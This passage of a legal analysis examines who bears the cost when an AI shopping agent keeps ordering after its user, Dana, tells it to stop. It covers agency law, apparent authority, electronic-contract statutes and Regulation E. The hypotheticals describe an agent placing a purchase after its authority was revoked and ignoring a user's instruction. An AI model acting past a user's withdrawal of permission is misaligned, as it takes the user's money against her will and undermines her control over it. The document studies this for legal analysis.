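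*AI Agents are not ready* disputes that users have this control. An AI agent's behavior depends on its model, hidden instructions, safety filters and other software, which come from several parties. The user can't see or change most of this, and no single party fills the legal role of agent. This objection is fair, but it may set too high a standard for control. Dana couldn't inspect a human assistant's mind either. Desai and Riedl report that a comment in the Restatement describes the principal's control as the ability to assess the agent's work, give instructions and end the relationship. A user can do all of that, at least if the AI agent stops when told to.

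Loyalty may be a bigger obstacle. DeMott states that a relationship without a duty of loyalty isn't agency, and Kolt doubts that AI agents from profit-seeking companies show the undivided loyalty the law expects. The problem is obvious when the provider is also the shop, as with Amazon's assistant, because a legal agent normally may not sell to its own principal without her informed consent. In Dana's case the provider and the shop are separate companies, which lessens this problem.

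A provider could also state in its terms that it is nobody's agent, but that wouldn't necessarily be decisive. The court in *Koricic* noted that conduct can create an agency relationship whatever the parties call it.

**Agency rules apply by analogy.** Desai and Riedl think engineers should use agency law as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet", though they don't want courts to apply it directly to software. For some purposes, software may meet those goals better than people do. A human agent can hide information from the principal despite a duty to disclose it, while a developer can build software that has little room to disobey such a rule. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) also use ideas from agency law to attribute what an AI system does to people and companies, without treating the system as a person.

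A court need not accept an analogy, but a legislature could write the borrowed rules into a statute. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July 2026, would do some of this. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) calls it one of the first serious federal efforts to regulate AI agents for consumers. According to a summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), the June draft would require the Federal Trade Commission to ensure that users can revoke an agent's authorisation and communicate this to large online platforms. Biometric Update reports that the draft would also forbid an agent to act against the user's directions or "reasonable expectations". The phrase "reasonable expectations" could cover an instruction that the user never withdrew but that was plainly out of date.

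Under existing law, the software is very unlikely to be a legal agent. The provider could plausibly be one if it takes continuing instructions from the user, but much depends on the product and on what the provider undertook to do. Who, if anyone, is the legal agent may not matter much in version A, because a service that ignores "stop" is faulty regardless, but it matters more in version E. If the software is only a tool, Dana needs to show that the product was supposed to act on news in her mailbox. If the provider is her legal agent, the rule on changed circumstances applies even though nobody specifically promised this.

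### When an AI agent has notice

Many rules on ending authority depend on notice, and it isn't obvious when software has it. Kolt points out that it is unclear how to determine what an AI agent "knows" or "should know", and that finding out what information a model holds is still an open scientific problem. But notice doesn't require actual knowledge, so a court could trace where a message went without examining the model's internal workings.

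Suppose that, in version A, Dana typed "stop buying that dog food" into the agent's chat on 8 June. The system saved the message, but the scheduled process that bought the food on 14 June never read it. The date the agent's authority ended depends on which event counts as notice.

| Event that counts as notice | Version A | Version E |
|---|---|---|
| The message arrives | Authority ended on 8 June | Doubtful, because the vet wrote to Dana and not to the agent |
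| The agent's system stores it | Authority ended on 8 June | Authority ended only if the agent saved the vet's news |
| The process that buys the food reads it | Authority was still in force on 14 June | Authority was still in force unless that process read the email |

For a direct instruction, the most sensible test of notice is whether the message has arrived. The provider offers the chat as the place to give instructions and designs everything that happens to a message afterwards, while Dana can't see any of it. If notice required the buying process to read her message, a provider with worse software would keep its authority for longer. Requiring the agent to store the message has a similar flaw. An agent's summary can drop a correction, as the compaction experiments showed, but a human assistant who forgets a message has still had notice of it.

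The rules on delegation support the same conclusion. A legal agent that appoints a subagent (another person or company) to do part of the job is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. If the provider is Dana's legal agent, it should hardly have less responsibility when it gives the job to another of its own processes.

The arrival test has to allow the agent some time to respond. If Dana's message arrives one second before the order goes out, it would be harsh to say the agent should have stopped, but six days is more than enough. Her message also has to be clear. A passing remark about the vet's plans would give notice of changed circumstances but would not revoke permission, and the agent would have to consider whether she still wanted the order.

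In version A, if the provider is Dana's legal agent, its actual authority ended on 8 June and the purchase breached its duty to her. She may be able to claim damages from it. The shop may still be able to hold her to the purchase, because ending actual authority doesn't by itself end apparent authority, the power that rests on what an outsider reasonably believes.

Version E is less certain. Access to a mailbox can't count as notice of everything in it, because then any agent allowed to search for a receipt would have to read thousands of messages. Much depends on what Dana asked the agent to do with her email. If it is only allowed to look up delivery confirmations and never opened the vet's message, its authority probably continued. But if it sorts her mail every morning, it had reason to know what the vet wrote.

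An agent that did open the email is in an even weaker position. A human assistant who read it on 8 June and ordered the old food on 14 June would struggle to explain why he hadn't at least asked. Kolt also cites a legal agent's duty to make reasonable efforts to pass on facts that it knows the principal would want or that are material to its duties to her. Under that duty, the assistant should have mentioned the order even if he wasn't sure that the new diet ruled it out.

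It is less clear how much skill the law should expect from software. Desai and Riedl describe the general standard as the care, competence and diligence that agents normally show in similar circumstances. Missing the connection between the email and the order looks careless by the standard of human assistants. The standard could be low if the comparison is with other AI agents, since even the best model in the *STALE* tests usually accepted an outdated fact when a question assumed it was true. The human comparison seems fairer when a provider sells its agent as a personal assistant, because otherwise a weakness common to the whole industry would excuse each company in it.

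In version D, the agent still had authority on 14 June because it had received nothing that should have made it doubt Dana's instruction. She had not complained about the three earlier orders, which made it more reasonable to believe that she wanted a fourth. The 105-day gap doesn't change this, because an adult dog can eat the same food for years. If the standing order were for puppy food, the passage of time alone would eventually be reason to doubt the order. An agent that knew the dog was eight weeks old in March should reasonably conclude, three years later, that its user no longer wants puppy food.

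## When outsiders may still rely on withdrawn authority

In version A, Dana's message ended the agent's actual authority on 8 June, at least if the provider is her legal agent. The shop heard nothing about it. On 14 June, the shop received an order for the usual food with a working card token and shipped the bag. If that order still binds Dana, she owes the shop $180 and must seek compensation from the provider.

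The shop would rely on apparent authority. Under the American Law Institute's definition, an agent or other actor has apparent authority when an outsider reasonably believes the actor may act for the principal, and that belief is traceable to the principal's own words or conduct. Even after actual authority ends, apparent authority lasts until it is "no longer reasonable" for the outsider to believe that the agent still has permission. It can survive even the principal's death if the outsider has no notice of it.

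An agent can't create apparent authority merely by claiming to have it. In New Jersey Courts' *Justin Gayles et al vs Sky Zone*, a trampoline park tried to enforce a waiver that a third party had signed on behalf of a parent, whose child then broke his leg. The park argued that it reasonably believed the signer had apparent authority, but the appeal court refused to accept this as a matter of law on the evidence so far. The dog-food shop has stronger evidence, because Dana paid for three orders, kept the food and never objected.

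### Paying for orders after the authority has ended

An English court decided a similar case, *Summers v Solomon*, in 1857. Solomon owned a jewellery shop and employed a manager to run it. The manager regularly ordered stock from Summers, and Solomon paid for it. After leaving the job, the manager ordered more jewellery in Solomon's name and disappeared with it. Solomon had to pay, because his earlier payments had led Summers to believe that the manager could order for him, and he had never told Summers that this had changed.

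The manager knew that he no longer worked for Solomon, but his knowledge did not affect Summers's claim. Similarly, the fact that Dana's agent had received her "stop" does not affect the shop's claim.

Higgins's *The Effect of Insanity on Agency Transactions* gives an example even closer to version A. A collector asks a friend to bid up to £75 for an antique table and writes to tell the auctioneers. He then finds a similar table elsewhere for £50 and withdraws the instruction, but tells only the friend. The friend buys the table anyway for £40, thinking the collector will be pleased with the price. The collector must pay, because the auctioneers never heard of the change. Higgins explains the result by distinguishing the friend's authority, which the collector had ended, from the friend's power to bind him, which would last until the auctioneers learned of the withdrawal.

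In *Drew v Nunn* (1879), the principal couldn't have warned anyone. Nunn had let a tradesman understand that he would pay for goods his wife ordered on credit. He later became insane, and while he was in a mental home she ordered boots and shoes. When he recovered, the tradesman sued him for the price and won. The three appeal judges agreed on the result for different reasons. Lord Justice Brett thought the insanity had ended the wife's authority, but that where "one of two persons both innocent must suffer", the loss should fall on the one whose representation caused the trouble. Lord Justice Cotton thought Nunn was liable for anything she bought before the tradesman had notice, whether or not her authority had ended. Lord Justice Bramwell thought her authority had continued because Nunn's insanity fell short of dementia.

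Under Brett's principle, Dana bears the loss in version A because she set up the arrangement, though she and the shop are both innocent. The principle applies only between her and the shop, so it doesn't settle whether the company that ignored her message should repay her.

An outsider's belief in the agent's authority can stop being reasonable even without formal notice. If the agent ordered ten bags to a new address, or resumed ordering after a year's silence, the shop should question whether Dana had authorized it. Nothing looked unusual on 14 June. A regular standing order strengthens the shop's position over time, since each payment is further evidence that Dana approves.

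### When the agent is liable instead

If the principal isn't bound, the outsider may be able to sue the agent, even if the agent didn't know his authority had lapsed. The leading English case is *Yonge v Toynbee* (1910). Toynbee hired solicitors to defend him against a defamation claim and informed the other side's solicitors by letter. He became insane before the claim formally began, but his solicitors didn't know and filed a defence for him. They told the other side once they found out, but the Court of Appeal still ordered them to pay the claimant's costs of the whole action.

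Two of the three judges relied on the implied warranty of authority, under which anyone who deals with an outsider on someone else's behalf implicitly promises that he has authority to do so. The rule came from *Collen v Wright* (1857), in which a man agreed to let a farm on behalf of an owner who hadn't authorised him. His honest belief that he had authority was no defence.

Before *Yonge*, courts were more lenient with agents who didn't know their authority had ended. *An Unwarranted Approach* (Warents, 2025) recounts *Smout v Ilbery* (1842), in which a widow ordered meat on her husband's behalf before she learned that he had died abroad. The butcher couldn't recover the price from her. In a 1900 case, solicitors whose client company had been dissolved without their knowledge had to pay only the costs that arose after they found out. *Yonge* replaced this approach with strict liability,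 which doesn't depend on fault.

Warents thinks the judges in *Yonge* gave the wrong reason. Courts had ordered solicitors to pay such costs since at least 1762, and in 1939 the House of Lords explained these orders as a way to discipline the court's own officers, not as damages for a broken warranty. If that is right, *Yonge* is weaker support for making a shopping service pay. But the warranty doesn't depend on *Yonge*, and Warents accepts that it is strict wherever it applies. A decision summarised in Maitland Chambers' *Bank of Scotland v Azam Qutb* (2012) also extends *Yonge* beyond solicitors to anyone who conducts a case for another person and represents that he has authority to do so.

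Higgins reconciles *Drew* and *Yonge* by looking at what each agent was trying to do. An insane person could make a binding purchase if the seller didn't know of his condition, but he couldn't conduct a lawsuit without a court-approved representative. So the wife could still bind her husband when she bought boots, but the solicitors could no longer bind their client. Buying dog food is clearly closer to the wife's purchase than to the solicitors' conduct of a lawsuit.

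The warranty would help the shop only if the sale doesn't bind Dana. The Restatement has a similar rule for a person who purports to contract for someone else but lacks the power to bind her. So if the provider is Dana's legal agent, it faces a claim either way in version A. If the sale binds Dana, she pays the shop and claims against the provider for acting after she said stop. If the sale doesn't bind her, the shop can claim against the provider without proving fault.

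A provider could try to close the second route by stating, in the credential its software presents at checkout, that it gives no warranty. Under the Restatement, there is no warranty if the agent tells the outsider so. And if the software is only Dana's tool, the provider may never have claimed to act for her, in which case it gave no warranty.

### Good faith without actual knowledge

Legislation on powers of attorney, documents in which one person authorises another to act in her place, protects outsiders more strongly. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a 2006 model law that more than half of the US states have adopted, the end of an agent's authority has no effect on an agent or outsider who acts under the power in good faith and without actual knowledge that the authority has ended, and what they do still binds the principal.

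"Good faith" in the Act means only honesty, so an outsider who should have suspected something, but honestly didn't, can rely on the document. At common law, he might lose because his belief wasn't reasonable. An agent in the solicitors' position in *Yonge* is also better off under the Act, because if his act still binds the principal, he hasn't broken any promise about his power to do so.

It is debatable whether the Act could apply to Dana's payment mandate. The Act covers any signed record that grants an agent authority to act in the principal's place, whatever the record is called, but the agent has to be a person. A mandate naming the provider could arguably qualify, but one naming only software probably couldn't. Legislators were thinking of people who look after an elderly relative's bank account, so a court may be reluctant to apply the Act to a monthly pet-food order.

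Under the Act, the outcome can also depend on whose knowledge counts within a company. For powers the principal acknowledged before a notary, a business lacks actual knowledge if the employee handling the transaction lacks it, even if a colleague knows. This rule refers to an employee handling the transaction, but an automated sale has none.

### What a merchant's software can believe

Apparent authority depends on a reasonable belief, and on 14 June nobody at the shop had a belief about Dana. The shop's software checked the stock, sent the payment request and printed a label. If software can't believe anything, one could argue that no automated shop can rely on apparent authority. Every user of an AI agent would then escape liability for any order the agent placed from such a shop after a revocation, however normal the order looked.

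The highest court to consider a related question is Singapore's Court of Appeal, in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange where B2C2 traded using its own program. A fault at Quoine cut off market prices, and B2C2's program sold ether at about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market rate. B2C2's programmer had set that price as a fallback for when market data ran out. Quoine reversed the trades and argued that the buyers had made a mistake that B2C2 knew about. Because a program has no knowledge of its own, the majority considered what the programmer knew when he wrote it. Quoine lost because the programmer hadn't expected that only mistaken buyers would pay his fallback price.

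This test suits facts that exist when somebody writes the program, but a revocation comes later. Whoever wrote the shop's checkout software knew nothing about Dana, so under that test alone the shop would hardly ever count as knowing that a customer had withdrawn an agent's authority. The majority did allow for what the programmer learned between writing the program and the trades. Lord Mance, who dissented, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and their circumstances. The majority also limited its reasoning to programs that always produce the same output from the same input. The shop's checkout probably works that way, even though Dana's agent doesn't.

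The history of apparent authority supports a less literal approach to belief. Barnes and Oldham (2021) argue in *The Legal Foundations of Apparent Authority* that the doctrine grew out of the move towards objective reasoning in contract law, in which judges ask how a reasonable person would have understood the parties. They reject the common view that it began as a form of estoppel, the rule that stops someone from denying a state of affairs after leading another person to rely on it.

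On their account, a court can ask whether a reasonable merchant, with the information the shop had on 14 June, would have taken the order as Dana's, without having to find that the checkout software believed anything. It can ask much the same question if her agent is merely a tool. Kleinberger's point that a program can't be a legal agent therefore matters less to the shop than to Dana's claim against the provider.

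### A revocation record that nobody consulted

The case is harder if the shop could easily have discovered the revocation. Suppose Dana's "stop" had reached a public register of withdrawn mandates, which the shop's software could have checked in a fraction of a second but didn't.

English banking law offers a comparison. *Tacking fraud* (2026) explains that a bank has no general duty to investigate whether a customer's agent who orders a payment is stealing from the customer. The duty arises only when the bank is "on inquiry", meaning it knows of particular circumstances that call for investigation. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank*, the UK Supreme Court preferred to explain this through the limits of apparent authority. A bank that has reason to doubt an agent can't rely on that agent's apparent authority to take money from the account.

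By that standard, the shop could accept Dana's order without checking the register, because nothing about the order called for it. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act would protect the shop at least as well, since a merchant who doesn't check has no actual knowledge of the withdrawal.

There is a good argument for expecting outsiders to do more to confirm an agent's authority. Barnes and Oldham describe late 18th-century merchants, who traded through agents in distant markets before the telegraph or the railway. An outsider might have waited weeks for a letter confirming an agent's authority. It made sense to let him rely on appearances, because the alternative was often no trade. Most of that justification disappears when an outsider can check the agent's authority automatically.

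This doesn't mean every shop must search every register. Registers may be incomplete or temporarily unavailable, and a small shop may not know which one an agent uses. How much checking is reasonable probably depends on normal practice. A shop whose checkout already receives the mandate's status would struggle to defend ignoring it, and one that switched the check off to avoid losing sales would have an even weaker defence. But a shop that had never joined a voluntary scheme used by a few large retailers could still reasonably rely on three months of paid orders.

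### Revocation delivered by machine

In *Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026), Blycha, Myint and colleagues propose sending the revocation to the merchant, so that the merchant doesn't have to check for it. Like the Restatement, they start from the rule that a principal remains bound to an outsider who deals with the agent in good faith and without notice of the revocation. They argue that ordinary notice can't keep up with an agent that deals with many businesses at machine speed.

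Their system would register each AI agent and link it to a responsible person or company. The agent would carry a signed credential, and each participating business would have a checkpoint that examines the credential before a transaction can proceed. If Dana withdrew her permission, the system would:

1. cancel the agent's credential and any credentials derived from it, including those of sub-agents;
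2. send the revocation to the checkpoints of the businesses the agent deals with;
3. record it in the registry afterwards;
4. log the times at which the authority ended and the agent was in fact stopped.

A shop that missed the revocation message could keep accepting the credential until it expired. The credential's lifetime therefore limits how long anyone could rely on it after a revocation, much as token expiry limited how long Dana was exposed.

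The legal effect would come mainly from contracts. A merchant could agree to check credentials and to treat a revocation as notice from the moment the registry records it. If it then accepted an order on a credential that had failed the check, it would struggle to argue that its reliance was reasonable. The contract could also decide who pays for orders placed in the interval. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that a registry entry would count as notice to businesses outside these contracts only if legislation made it so.

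The proposal has two problems for a consumer like Dana. First, the registry is updated after the checkpoints when an authority is revoked, so a shop that only consults the registry could briefly see the authority listed as valid after it has ended. Second, the proposal lets contracts require a notice period before a revocation takes effect. That may suit two companies winding down a supply arrangement, but under the Restatement Dana can end her agent's actual authority at once, whatever she agreed. The agent's credential would then keep working after its authority had ended, which is the gap the system is meant to close. The proposal is also still a design, and Blycha and colleagues list testing it in practice among the open questions.

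### Whether the sale itself binds Dana

Apparent authority matters only if the exchange between the agent and the checkout software can create a contract, which it can in almost all of the United States. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Under section 14, the parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no human knew of or reviewed what they did. An electronic agent under the Act is any program that acts without human review, and the official comments treat it as a tool of the person who uses it.

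Section 14 establishes that a contract can exist, but it doesn't establish that Dana is a party to it. A separate section attributes an electronic record to a person if it was her act. The comments give the example of a company's computer that its owner has programmed to reorder stock within set limits. That example closely matches Dana's arrangement in April, but it fits less well on 14 June in version A, because by then she had told the program to stop. The Act leaves the effect of that instruction to the general law, which means apparent authority or the objective test in contract.

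Section 10 lets a person undo a mistake she made in an automated transaction with someone else's program if the program gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must notify the other side promptly after learning of the error, take reasonable steps to return what she received, and not have used or benefited from it. The typical case is a customer who types 11 instead of 1 on a site with no confirmation page.

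This provision doesn't cover Dana. She made no error on 1 March, when she wanted the food, and on 14 June her agent, not Dana herself, dealt with the shop's program. The agent made no error in sending the order. Another part of section 10 helps a party who followed an agreed procedure for detecting errors when the other party didn't. But it covers errors that arise in transmission, and this order arrived exactly as the agent sent it.

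### Versions A and C

In version A, the shop can most likely hold Dana to the purchase. Three paid orders gave the shop good reason to believe that the agent could buy for her, and nothing suggested that this had changed. If the provider is her legal agent, she would then have a claim against it for the $180, less any benefit she gets from the food. Ending the agent's authority wouldn't necessarily end her contract with the provider. In *Blankley v Central Manchester and Manchester Children's University Hospitals NHS Trust* (2014), an English case reported by Mental Health Law Online, a client had lost mental capacity, and the judge held that the loss of her solicitor's authority didn't automatically end their contract.

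If the agent filled in the checkout form as Dana would have, the shop had no belief about anyone's authority because it thought Dana herself was ordering. The Restatement's estoppel rule could still make her liable if she carelessly caused that belief, or knew of it and took no reasonable steps to correct it. But she had told the agent to stop and had no reason to expect another order, so it is hard to call her careless. The shop has a better argument that an order from her account, paid for with her card, looked like her consent.

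The choice of theory could also matter if Dana spotted the confirmation email within minutes and wrote to the shop before anyone packed the bag. She might already be bound by the contract under apparent authority, but under estoppel the shop would have to show that it had changed its position in reliance on the order.

In version C, Dana told the shop, but not the agent, that she didn't want to buy. On a literal reading of the Restatement, revocation takes effect when the agent has notice, so the agent still had actual authority on 14 June, and the shop could argue that the order binds her for that reason alone. This argument should fail. A sale needs agreement between Dana and the shop, and the shop can't reasonably treat a message from her software as better evidence of her wishes than a message from Dana herself.

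The shop has a stronger argument if it couldn't tell who placed the new order, because a customer who cancels on 8 June and orders again on 14 June may have changed her mind. Much therefore depends on what Dana wrote and what the shop could see. The shop could take a later order as hers if she wrote only "Please cancel my dog food", but not if she wrote "My AI agent may keep ordering this, so please don't accept it", especially if the payment data showed that an agent was involved and Dana wasn't present.

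Her message may have gone to a customer service inbox that the checkout software never reads. The shop shouldn't benefit from that, for the same reason that a provider shouldn't benefit from losing a message in its own system. If her message was clear, the shop should bear the loss in version C, and it would have no good claim against the provider, whose agent still had actual authority when it placed the order.

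## Bank accounts and debit cards in the United States

If the $180 came out of Dana's bank account, she may be able to recover it from the bank, whatever she owes the shop. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 through Regulation E, which covers debit cards, ACH debits and most other electronic payments from a consumer's account. A consumer who promptly reports an unauthorised transfer loses little or nothing, and the bank bears the rest. But a payment that the consumer didn't want, or even forbade, does not always count as unauthorised under Regulation E.

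### What makes a transfer unauthorised

The CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* sets three conditions:

1. A person other than the consumer initiated the transfer.
2. That person had no actual authority to initiate it.
3. The consumer received no benefit from it.

A transfer that meets all three can still fall outside the definition. The exclusion that matters most to Dana covers transfers by a person to whom she gave an "access device", such as a debit card, until she tells her bank that this person may no longer make transfers. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, gives the example of a relative or colleague who goes beyond what the consumer allowed. Until the consumer notifies the bank, she is "fully liable" for that person's transfers.

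Suppose Dana lends her brother her debit card for groceries and later tells him to stop using it. If he keeps shopping, he no longer has actual authority, but Dana pays for everything he buys until she tells the bank. The AI agent in version A, which pays with her debit card, is in the same position as her brother because she told it to stop but didn't tell the bank. If the exclusion applies to AI agents, she bears the full $180. If a thief had stolen the card and spent the same amount, and she had reported it promptly, she would have owed at most $50.

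Regulation E refers only to actual authority, so what the shop reasonably believed makes no difference here. The credit card rules also count apparent authority. Between Dana and her bank, the outcome usually depends on whether she told the bank.

In Version B, Dana told only her bank, so the exclusion no longer applies. But under agency law the agent kept its actual authority until it heard from her, and a transfer made with actual authority isn't unauthorised. Read literally, the wording therefore protects Dana only if she tells both the agent and the bank. A court should reject that reading, because it would let a bank ignore a customer who had told it plainly that the agent must not pay. The commentary also treats notice to the bank as enough to end the consumer's liability, although its example is someone who exceeded his authority. Until a court or the CFPB settles the point, the safe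 course is to tell both.

### Whether the exclusion covers AI agents

Lawyers disagree about how clear the answer is. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, calls disputes between users and banks "largely settled". In the firm's view, anyone who shares payment credentials with an agent, "human or AI", bears the consequences unless the bank broke its own security rules or knew the user had revoked the agent's authority.

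Eric Goldberg and Lenora Lynham of Davis Wright Tremaine are less certain in their white paper with the Consumer Bankers Association. They warn of an "access device" trap, in which a consumer who shares credentials with an AI agent becomes liable for everything the agent does beyond its authority. But the Consumer Bankers Association also says it is unclear how the exclusion applies to AI agents, and it leaves open whether such a consumer has provided an access device at all. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* notes that the CFPB has not addressed the question directly. In November 2026, Chargeflow, which sells tools for handling payment disputes, still found no CFPB guidance on AI agents.

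Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, so Dana could argue that she didn't furnish her card to a person when she gave it to software. But the same definition can defeat her claim, because a transfer is unauthorised only if a person other than the consumer initiated it. If the agent is merely her tool, either she initiated the payment herself or no person did, and she fails that condition. If the provider initiated it, she meets the condition, but the provider is then the obvious person to whom she furnished the card.

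The tool view also disadvantages her if she tells the bank that the agent may no longer pay. Because that view treats every payment by the agent as her own act, the next payment would still be hers. She would have to rely on her right to stop payment, which is also limited.

Dana's argument about the access device is better. Regulation E defines the term as a means of access "that may be used by the consumer" to initiate transfers. Her debit card fits the definition, but she can't use a token that works only for the provider's software. She could therefore argue that she gave the provider permission to pay but never gave it an access device.

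The bank would answer that the token works only because it is linked to her card. It could also cite the Act's exclusion, which in OpenJurist's *15 USC 1693a* covers a person furnished with "the card, code, or other means of access". That provision does not require that the consumer be able to use the means of access. If Dana typed her card number into the provider's app, the bank should win this point.

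The outcome is less predictable if Dana never handed over a card number. Suppose the card network issues the provider a new token every 24 hours. The token used for the 14 June payment didn't exist on 8 June, when she told the agent to stop, so it is hard to say that she furnished it. A court might still hold that she furnished the underlying card in March and that each token only replaces the last. Neither the regulation nor its commentary addresses credentials that renew automatically after the user has objected.

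"Furnished" means more than "handed over". Under the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, a consumer tricked by a fraudster into sharing account details hasn't furnished an access device, and the fraudster's transfers are unauthorised. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, asks whether this could help a user whose AI tool buys 260 chicken nuggets, if she shared her card details on the understanding that it would never do such a thing. Dana could try a similar argument if her provider had promised that "stop" takes effect immediately while knowing that it often didn't. But the CFPB's examples are phishing and callers who pretend to be from the bank. A provider whose software loses a message has usually made a mistake, not committed fraud.

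The FAQs also treat a transfer as unauthorised when a hacker breaks into a consumer's phone and pays from her mobile wallet. Someone who hijacked Dana's agent would be in much the same position, so she has better protection against a criminal who takes over her agent than against an agent that ignores her.

### If the provider is a financial institution

The regulation requires Dana to notify the "financial institution", and on the best contrary reading of the exclusion, that could be the provider of her agent. The term covers banks and also a company that issues an access device and agrees with a consumer to provide electronic transfers. The CFPB applies this to some non-bank payment apps, including mobile wallets that pay from a user's debit card. If the provider runs such a wallet, Dana's "stop" on 8 June was notice to a financial institution, and the provider would have the same duty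 as a bank to investigate errors.

Whether an agent's provider qualifies as a financial institution depends on its product. A provider that only enters the user's existing card number at a checkout hasn't issued anything. When Meta's Muse pays through Link, the wallet belongs to Stripe, so Stripe is more likely to be the financial institution, but the user gives her instructions to Meta's agent.

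Another difficulty is that Regulation E doesn't count a transfer "by the financial institution or its employee" as unauthorised. If the provider is the institution and its own software places the order, the provider could rely on that exclusion, but Dana still shouldn't bear the loss. The CFPB commentary frees consumers from liability for erroneous or fraudulent transfers by an institution's employee, and it would be odd to hold the institution less responsible for its software. Dana could also report the payment as an "incorrect" transfer, a separate type of error.

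Even if notice to the provider counts, Dana's bank may not be bound by it. The Act refers to notifying the financial institution "involved", and here two are involved. The FAQs require the bank to investigate disputed debit card payments that a customer made through another company's app, but that duty arises after the payment and doesn't mean the bank had notice beforehand. The argument is therefore more likely to give Dana a claim against the provider than against her bank. That would still be useful, because ordinary payment disputes don't reach the provider. Wilson Sonsini's *Agentic Payments Playbook* (2025) already includes, in its list of rules for payment businesses to consider, the duties of companies that provide transfers without holding the account.

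### Whether Dana benefited from the food

If the exclusion doesn't apply to Dana, she still has to meet the third condition, that she received no benefit from the transfer. Under the regulation, a transfer that benefits the consumer isn't unauthorised. The Consumer Bankers Association's white paper mistakenly treats a benefit as helping the consumer's case, saying that the exclusion for furnished access devices doesn't apply if she received one.

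Dana has a bag of prescription food that her dog can't eat and the shop won't take back. The bank can argue that she benefited, because she received what she paid for and could sell it or give it to a neighbour. She can reply that the no-benefit condition exists to stop people from keeping both the goods and the money, and that food she has no use for doesn't benefit her. The regulation and its commentary don't define "benefit".

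A case under the credit card rules, *Citibank v. Gifesman* (2001), suggests that courts may read "benefit" broadly. According to the Consumer Bankers Association, a cardholder had received $25 a month for letting someone else use his account. The Connecticut appeal court held that because he had benefited, he couldn't call later charges unauthorised, even if another person had made them. A bank would argue that $180 worth of dog food is a larger benefit than $25. But the cardholder was paid for the arrangement that led to the charges, while Dana gained nothing she wanted. Her argument is stronger if she leaves the bag sealed and offers to return it.

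### Limits on liability

If a transfer does count as unauthorised, the consumer's liability depends on how quickly she reports it. The eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* sets these limits:

| When the consumer tells the bank | Most she can owe |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning that her card or other access device was lost or stolen | $50 |
| After those two business days | $500 |
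| More than 60 days after the bank sent the first statement showing an unauthorised transfer | No limit on transfers made after the 60 days and before her report; the limits above may still apply to earlier ones |

The customer never owes more than the amount of the transfers. To charge her for transfers made after the two-day or 60-day deadline, the bank must also show that they wouldn't have happened if she had reported in time. The deadlines are longer if something like a hospital stay delayed her.

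The first two limits don't fit Dana's case well, because nobody lost or stole her card. Under the regulation's wording, only the 60-day deadline would then matter. However, a bank might still claim up to $50 from her, because the part of the U.S. Code's *§ 1693g. Consumer liability* that allows this amount for an unauthorised transfer doesn't mention loss or theft.

The difference grows if Dana doesn't notice the payments. Suppose that in version A the agent keeps ordering on the 14th of each month, and the first unwanted order appears on a statement the bank sends on 30 June. Dana reports it on 1 October, after four orders. The 60 days ended on 29 August. If the transfers are unauthorised, she bears the $180 September order and perhaps $50 of the earlier ones. If the exclusion applies, she bears all four orders, a total of $720.

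Carelessness doesn't raise these limits. In the CFPB's example, a consumer who writes her PIN on her debit card is still protected. A bank's terms can lower her liability, but they can't remove rights that the Act gives her.

Dana can notify the bank in person, by phone or in writing, and a letter counts as notice when she posts it. Notice is effective once she has taken reasonable steps to inform the bank, even if the right employee never hears of it. The bank may also have notice even if she doesn't contact it, if it learns of circumstances that reasonably suggest an unauthorised transfer. An alert from the card network that she had withdrawn the agent's permission might qualify. But that rule is part of the limits on liability, and the exclusion ends only when "the consumer" has notified the bank, so an automated alert may not end it.

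### Proof and investigation

The Act requires the bank to show that a disputed transfer was authorised. Benton (2025), in *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E*, explains that if the bank can't, it must treat the transfer as unauthorised and correct the error within the limits above. Lande expects consumers to have to show that they received no benefit, but that requirement isn't in the Act.

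The burden of proof helps Dana less than it seems to. If she makes the natural complaint, "I told my agent to stop", she reveals that she had given an agent access to her account. If she says only that she didn't make the purchase, the bank may be able to prove the same thing with a token issued for an AI agent. The records that payment companies are building to make agents trustworthy could therefore also help a bank establish the exclusion.

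She still has a right to a proper investigation, which follows these steps:

1. Dana reports the error, orally or in writing, within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that first shows it. The bank may ask her to confirm an oral report in writing within 10 business days.
2. The bank investigates promptly and normally finishes within 10 business days.
3. If it needs longer, it can take up to 45 calendar days from her report, but it generally has to credit the disputed money to her account in the meantime. It may hold back $50 if it reasonably believes an unauthorised transfer occurred. For point-of-sale debit card payments, the limit is 90 days.
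4. The bank reports the result within three business days of finishing, and corrects any error within one business day of finding it.
5. If it finds no error, it must explain why in writing and tell Dana she can ask for the documents it relied on. It can then take back the temporary credit.

The bank can't reject her claim just because of the three earlier orders. The CFPB found that one institution had failed to investigate reasonably when it summarily denied disputes from customers who had bought from the same merchant before. Federal Reserve examiners, in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Under Regulation E*, also object to banks that ask a customer to try to resolve the dispute with the merchant first. The U.S. Code entitles consumers to triple damages for some failures in the error resolution process. But in version A, even a careful investigation may show that the exclusion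 applies.

### Stopping a recurring payment

A consumer also has the right to stop a "preauthorized" transfer before it happens, without having to show that anyone lacked authority. A preauthorized transfer is one that she has approved in advance to recur at "substantially regular intervals", such as a monthly ACH debit by the dog-food shop.

Under the eCFR's *§ 1005.10 Preauthorized transfers*, Dana can stop such a debit by telling her bank at least three business days before its scheduled date. In version B she called on 8 June about a payment due on 14 June, which is early enough whatever day of the week the 8th was. The bank may require written confirmation within 14 days of the call, here by 22 June. If she never sends it, the bank must still stop the June debit but can let the July one through.

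Dana can also revoke the shop's permission to collect. Once she has told the bank, the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.10 Preauthorized Transfers* requires it to block all future payments of that debit from the "designated payee-originator", the business that collects the money. The bank must do this without waiting for the shop to stop sending requests. But it can ask for proof within 14 days that Dana has told the shop too, and it may pay later debits if she doesn't provide it.

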